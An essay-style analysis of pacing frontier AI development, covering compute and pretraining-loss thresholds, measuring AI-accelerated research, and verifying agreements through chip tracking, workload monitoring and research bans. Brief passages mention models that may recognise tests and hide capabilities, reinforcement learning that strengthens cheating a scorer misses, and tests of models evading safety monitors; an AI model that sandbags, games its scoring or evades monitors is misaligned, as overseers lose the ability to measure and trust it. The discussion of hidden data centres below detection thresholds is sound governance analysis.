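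Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains at small scale. They trained models using different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. For developers with few chips and only public methods, compute thresholds may therefore erode more slowly than the table suggests. But the largest training runs in the study used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, so the result is weak evidence about frontier companies.

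Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A law that relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would therefore miss most of that year's models from a leading developer.

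The EU's law has a partial remedy. The Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk anyway, because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not. Compute then serves as a first filter, but officials still need some other measure to judge the cases it gets wrong.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

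Compute thresholds become less effective over time because they ignore improvements in method. A measurement of the trained model would include those improvements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss. Pachocki published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5, even though competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every fragment of a test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

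loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of fragments and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigned to the correct ones. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI tests its models on text from its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50 per cent. Evidently, systems with small differences in loss can have very different abilities.

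Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. This is a form of pacing, since each limit would give way to a lower one. Loss has some advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

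Where to set a limit on pretraining loss depends on how fast loss is falling, and the rate has recently increased. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A regulator who chose 0.70 in 2025 because it seemed comfortably distant would have badly overestimated how long models would take to reach it.

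The sevenfold figure is uncertain. METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two indices that combine many benchmarks into one score show no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Improving that ability would raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

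Forum contributor gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, and that a model of about March 2026 then gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once. On this account, the company was catching up, so the steep decline should not continue indefinitely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape may result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the company admits it has little text to test on. Nobody disputes that loss fell, but these explanations imply very different limits for 2027.

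### What a limit on loss would miss

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss alone. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, companies can alter their loss figures by changing how they train or test, and a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Good evidence supports the first objection. Faisal gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

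| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

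Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the company's progress came after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a minimum loss slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could have kept to it for most of that time and still developed its reasoning models.

The second objection is that companies could manipulate the measured loss. A limit on loss forbids models that predict too well, so a company benefits from making its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text fragment containing a Z, which would make its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors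 would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. Some cases, such as a new way of splitting text into fragments, would be ambiguous even to an honest auditor.

The third objection is that companies might respond to a limit by building smaller pretrained models and using more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also strengthens cheating that the scorer misses, so the limit could leave developers with models that are less capable and harder to trust. Kaplan does not show that this would happen, but companies would clearly have an incentive to make the switch. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

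Another concern is an overhang, meaning progress that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies could not yet use. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could quickly return close to their old trend. A rival might also steal the methods in the meantime.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the time gained beforehand, and there may be no jump if the limit lasts or companies relax it gradually. They would add limits on research into pretraining methods. They think an incomplete standard would be worth having because others could amend it. This is a reasonable defence of a limit on loss as a first step, but it means accepting that a single number would not be enough.

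### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's proposed legal limit on how fast AI may improve AI would address recursive self-improvement directly, but it would require someone to measure that speed. METR, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

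METR judged that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

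Explaining why progress sped up is harder still. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some staff put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic adopted it later. If so, the switch to reinforcement learning would have triggered a rule meant for AI-driven acceleration. METR's finding that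 AI probably explains most of the change is more plausible for late 2026 than for late 2025, when METR itself thinks other factors contributed, but public evidence does not settle the matter.

Better evidence exists, but most of it is not public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that confidential details in the report might speed up its competitors. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is sensible, which makes the problem harder to solve. If the best evidence about the speed of progress also helps competitors go faster, publishing it partly defeats the purpose of measuring it.

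*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic is above or below two.

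In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the unpublished version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

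A company that decides for itself whether it has reached such a threshold has some freedom to choose the answer, at least for a few months. But the word "expects" in the policy was useful because it let Anthropic act on a forecast. A rule that required an observed doubling might have left the company and its critics arguing over small differences in measurement.

### Combining measures and letting evaluators in

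Few supporters of pacing now rely on a single number. Kaplan, by Faisal's account, wants companies to track three measures together: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, the results of tests in which models try to evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would check the results. Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how it divides its computing power, as described in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such figures could show, for example, whether a company was moving chips from safety work to building its next model.

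Several measures cover more ground than one, but someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose three independent tests each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. If development stops whenever any test flags a model, the tests together catch 97 per cent of dangerous models but also flag 27 per cent of harmless ones. If it stops only when all three flag a model, they flag almost no harmless models but catch just 34 per cent of dangerous ones. Real tests also tend to share weaknesses, so combining them would help less than these figures suggest. Disagreement is likely in practice, as when Epoch AI, a research group, compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of recent acceleration in three of them.

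Evaluators inside companies can partly solve the secrecy problem because they can examine material that a company will not publish. They can also notice tricks that an agreed formula would miss. But in METR's case, Anthropic could decline requests and remove passages, so the public had to take METR's word for much of the argument. A law could require companies to give evaluators full access and let them report to a regulator in confidence. This would still require enough competent evaluators and a regulator willing to act on evidence it could not show the public.

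A more direct approach is to tie restrictions to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use a biological weapon. Testers might ask novices to attempt a simulated version of the work, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds. Algorithmic progress does not weaken such a threshold, because the threshold applies however the model acquired the ability.

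Tests of general ability are harder to interpret. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

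*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress, so a limit based on time horizons could take effect about five months too early or too late. That is a serious error for a company that wants to release a product, but it does not make the measure useless.

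Capability tests can examine only a model that already exists, at least in part, so a limit has to be set some way below the dangerous level of capability. Frontier models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. The full title of a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A model that recognises a test, as Claude Opus 5.5 may have done in the UK AISI follow-up, could also hide its capabilities.

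### Waiting for a better measure

Someone who accepts all this might conclude that governments should wait for a better measure, and progress towards one has been quick. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026, METR analysed them two days later, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Waiting also avoids committing to a poor threshold, which, like a technology, can become entrenched as companies plan around it and officials build procedures on it.

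Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A critic can fairly use this against any proposed limit, because nobody can explain why a loss of 0.70 should be safe and 0.69 dangerous. But for the same reason, nobody can promise that the next small fall in loss will be harmless, so the remark equally undermines confidence in having no limit.

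The speed of progress affects the choice more directly. Suppose a government needs six months to notice a problem and respond, and algorithmic progress is sixfold a year. After six months, a company will be able to do as much with its existing computing power as it could now do with 2.4 times as much. To act in time, the government has to set its limit at least that far below the dangerous level. If progress is twice as fast, a 36-fold gain each year, the margin has to be sixfold. A government that does not know which rate applies, and that fears the danger more than the delay, has to plan for the faster one. Uncertainty about speed is therefore a reason for an earlier limit if the danger is serious and hard to reverse.

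This reasoning needs some estimate of where the danger begins. Without one, an anxious regulator could keep widening the margin until it covered models that people already use safely, which would increase C. Larsen and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing that safety and security are already inadequate, so the limit should be set at the present frontier for at least a few months. Someone who thinks current models pose little risk would set the limit higher. That disagreement is about Δp, and better measurement would only partly resolve it.

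Some restrictions need very little measurement. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period before a new model may work on its successor is also based on time. Such rules require a definition of a new frontier model but no theory of how loss relates to danger. Their weakness is that they control when a company takes its next step but not how large that step is.

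Measurement problems are a strong objection to writing one number into law and leaving it there for years. They are a weaker objection to a temporary limit that evaluators review every few months using several measures, because people can correct it, as Collingridge recommended. A limit that turns out too strict delays progress by some months and perhaps creates an overhang, but these are easier to put right than a loss of control.

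## Whether violations could be detected

Even a well-chosen limit achieves little if one party can secretly exceed it. In 2000, Joy expected checking compliance to require inspections on an unprecedented scale. Researchers have since worked out much of what inspectors would do. How hard violations are to detect depends mostly on how many chips they require.

Suppose several governments agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Each government declares how many AI chips its country has, where they are and who owns them, and developers declare what they use the chips for. Inspectors count the chips, measure what the chips are doing and compare the results with the declarations. They also search for undeclared chips. The treaty has to treat acts such as hiding a data centre or turning inspectors away as violations, even if nobody can prove that a training run exceeded the limit. Inspectors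 report their findings to the member governments, which decide how to respond. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the responses start with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offender's project.

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to leave verification to a single inspectorate. Scher and colleagues want an international technical body to coordinate the checks, but would also let the United States and China each gather their own evidence. Strong inspection rights have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. As Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, members can demand an inspection of any facility in any other member state at short notice. The host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

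Inspectors do not have to catch every violation immediately. If they find a breakout, meaning a secret advance beyond the agreed limit, before the violator finishes, other governments still have time to act. Much therefore depends on how long a secret project would take. *AI breakout time* proposes copying the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb.

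### Why inspectors would count chips

AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds and hide them on a small drive, but frontier developers need thousands of expensive chips, and the electricity and cooling to run them. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

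Chip production is even more concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register every new AI chip and track it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

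Tracking chip production does not cover chips that people already own. It also becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models on fewer chips, or on chips spread across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Such a cluster draws about 6 megawatts, probably too little to reveal it. They recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for data centres.

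### How small a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They sort the measures in eight published proposals by task. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations and six satellite surveillance. Two offer no way to find hidden data centres. One of these is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

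The proposals also disagree about what inspectors would look for. Only four limit training compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so a run that exceeds the highest needs far more chips than one that just exceeds the lowest, and is far easier to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail. A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. Below that, the smaller the site, the more ordinary it looks. The last column of the table shows how much training each site could do, assuming that each chip has a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of it.

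| H100-equivalents | Power | What inspectors might notice | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal even deliberately | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants on a fairly small building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10²³ |

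In 100 days, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. In about ten months, the same chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. A data centre at the edge of detectability could therefore train a model on a scale close to that of some frontier models.

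However, repeating a frontier training run is easier than working out how to do one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 12 million H100-equivalents were in service at the end of 2025, assuming chips take two quarters to install. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world total, or at least 2.4 million on that estimate. A secret project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than half a per cent as much compute as those three companies combined for the experiments that precede a successful run. It would do much better if it could steal or copy the methods.

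The 10,000-chip estimate is weak because it comes from a single test of a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. They also say that the estimate assumes no deliberate concealment, and that they cannot rule out a government hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tries hard.

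Ownership records set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

Detection therefore depends as much on the choice of limit as on the quality of the satellites. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations but less than three days to reach 10²⁴. About 290 chips could reach 10²⁴ in 100 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no reliable way to detect so few from outside. A higher limit is easier to enforce, which raises q, the probability that the restriction holds. But it also permits more dangerous models, which lowers Δp, the reduction in risk.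 Algorithmic progress also keeps reducing the number of chips a dangerous run requires.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can most easily verify that chips are switched off. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests visiting large data centres to see whether they are using a lot of power and cooling. Switching off the chips would also shut down AI services that people rely on, so governments would prefer to allow inference (running existing models). Inspectors would then need to tell inference from training.

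One way to detect prohibited training is to measure the electric current that a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during two permitted uses, idling and inference, and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise in five ways. The sensor works without the operator's cooperation, but someone has to supply an honest recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training with no sign that it has failed.

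Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or use another method to check the alarms.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system in which a company commits to a particular model and can then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify pacing rules. The proofs would show which model produced a response, but inspectors would still have to establish that no other chips were doing something else.

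Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against concentrating on checks that allow no training at all. Verifying that a training run stays within an agreed limit is harder, but it would let some development continue. Researchers have not finished either kind of tool. David (in Somerville) (2026) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

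Governments can already verify a complete shutdown of the data centres they know about, which answers one version of the feasibility objection. The lack of finished verification tools therefore mainly raises C, the cost of restricting. But being able to verify a shutdown does not help governments find data centres they do not know about.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter limit on chips than satellites could enforce. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would monitor these runs to check that they used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and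 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers could not legally repeat either run.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the 16-chip limit leaves a wide margin at first. To find larger clusters, governments would combine supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and rewards or protection for informants. This would be demanding, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to know how well it would catch determined cheats.

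Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit would not stay adequate. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink threefold a year too. A limit of 16 H100 chips would fall to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two, and by the third year a single H100 would exceed it. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor these, and they think it would be wrong to try.

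Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, which would normally take roughly two years. An invention of that size during a halt could make the chip limit obsolete before governments had time to lower it.

For these reasons, the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a chip limit effective for decades.

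Even then, the draft leaves a short breakout time, because existing chips would stay in use for inference and a government that openly abandoned the agreement could quickly turn them back to training. Dismantling the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues rejected this to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

### When the banned thing is an idea

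Research is harder to detect than a data centre. Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, later examined how governments could enforce the draft's research ban. He cites Barnett's study of the improvements in method behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of these improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

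Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. Detection is also more manageable because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do this work. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative.

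Scher lists 28 measures, twelve of which apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as existing AI companies. Inspectors could work at these organisations full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could search a company's code for forbidden research and report only what is relevant to compliance. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the company cannot explain, which might reveal that it had used a forbidden idea.

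Detecting secret projects requires other methods, including interviews, searches and rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. That programme suggests money can persuade people to report secrets, though an employee of a secret government laboratory would face much greater danger than a bank employee. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

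Scher ranks the measures by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, and says that some are not ready to use. The list gives governments many measures to try, but little idea of how often they would succeed. A research ban would probably be easiest to enforce against law-abiding companies and hardest against a state running its own secret project.

Automation could make violations harder to detect. If AI systems do most of the research, the number of skilled people no longer limits how much of it can happen in secret, and copying an AI system is easier than recruiting a researcher. A research ban would therefore be easier to enforce if it began before AI could do the research. Scher includes preventing the development and spread of AI systems that can do research among the 28 measures.

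### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Pacing within one country requires less detective work, because the companies are known and have to obey its courts. Auditors could check how each company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the following procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when and on what data.
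2. AI systems and staff classify each job as work that makes models more capable or as something else, such as serving customers or safety research.
3. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Because the company keeps earning money from its chips, a slowdown is cheaper than a shutdown.

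Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs an audit like this. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, a company that promises to keep a new model away from research has to show that none of its chips are running it for research. Auditors have to confirm that the jobs they can see match the company's description and that the company has no hidden chips.

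Companies and regulators could disagree about what counts as capabilities work, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) notes that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. This would leave companies little to argue about but would also restrict safety research. The paper prefers a narrower definition that errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety work, because its competitors would benefit too. But it might keep its most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

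Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure would not withstand a company determined to mislead the auditors, but they claim that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and they published it quickly. In the version on their blog, they say they are not very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

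If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows but still far below 64 per cent. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had slowed down a great deal, but it could not settle a dispute about a few percentage points.

The same audit might not satisfy rival governments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, provide too little protection against secret development. A court can punish a company that lies about its totals, but governments have no such authority over each other, so each would want more detailed evidence.

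### The surveillance objection

Critics can accept that governments would catch most violations and still object to the methods. In the inequality, lost privacy and lost trade secrets add to C. If a government used its new powers against political opponents and the restriction failed anyway, that harm would also add to F. Critics could object to many of the measures Scher lists, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher accepts that some of the measures may prove undesirable.

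*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would examine a data centre's work and release only a report in a format both sides had agreed in advance. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or infrastructure. If such methods work, inspectors could learn that a data centre complied without learning its owner's secrets. They would offer less protection to a researcher who had to answer questions about years of private work.

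Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The comparison is fair, but it depends on the superintelligence obeying its owners. Scher and colleagues expect developers to fail to make it obey, so their reply should persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

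They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. This precedent applies better to monitoring chips than to monitoring research, because nuclear inspectors mostly look for rare materials in a limited number of places, while a good deal of AI research needs only a few chips and a computer.

How much surveillance a restriction needs depends on its type and how long it lasts. Auditing a few companies mainly affects people whose employers may already monitor their work devices. A chip register affects anyone who owns half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware. During a halt that lasts for decades, governments have to either let research continue and monitor smaller and smaller computers, or ban research and monitor researchers.

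Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers, who are far fewer than the owners of computers. Having fewer people to monitor becomes less of an advantage once AI systems can do the research, because inspectors then have to monitor how people use AI as well. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but inspectors who read the instructions given to an AI system also read what its users wrote.

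## Whether rivals would restrain themselves

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but a government that expects to gain more by racing will not sign one. American critics usually make the simpler argument that if the United States stops, China will overtake it. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

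Chinese ambitions give the objection some weight. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Enterprise Institute's response to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

A country that stops developing AI alone for long enough will probably lose its lead. The objection is weaker against an agreement under which its rival stops too, because neither then falls behind. Whether they would keep to the agreement depends on what each could gain by cheating.

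### When each side prefers restraint

Suppose two equally matched countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A country that wins the race safely gets 100, and one that loses but survives gets 20. If both hold back, each gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each would also get 60 on average if there were no risk of catastrophe. But if either races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what one country gets at two levels of risk.

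| | r = 20%, rival holds back | r = 20%, rival races | r = 60%, rival holds back | r = 60%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 16 | 60 | 8 |
| Country races | 80 | 48 | 40 | 24 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 48 rather than 16 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 48, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Because each country gains by breaking a promise to hold back, an agreement needs some way to catch and punish cheats.

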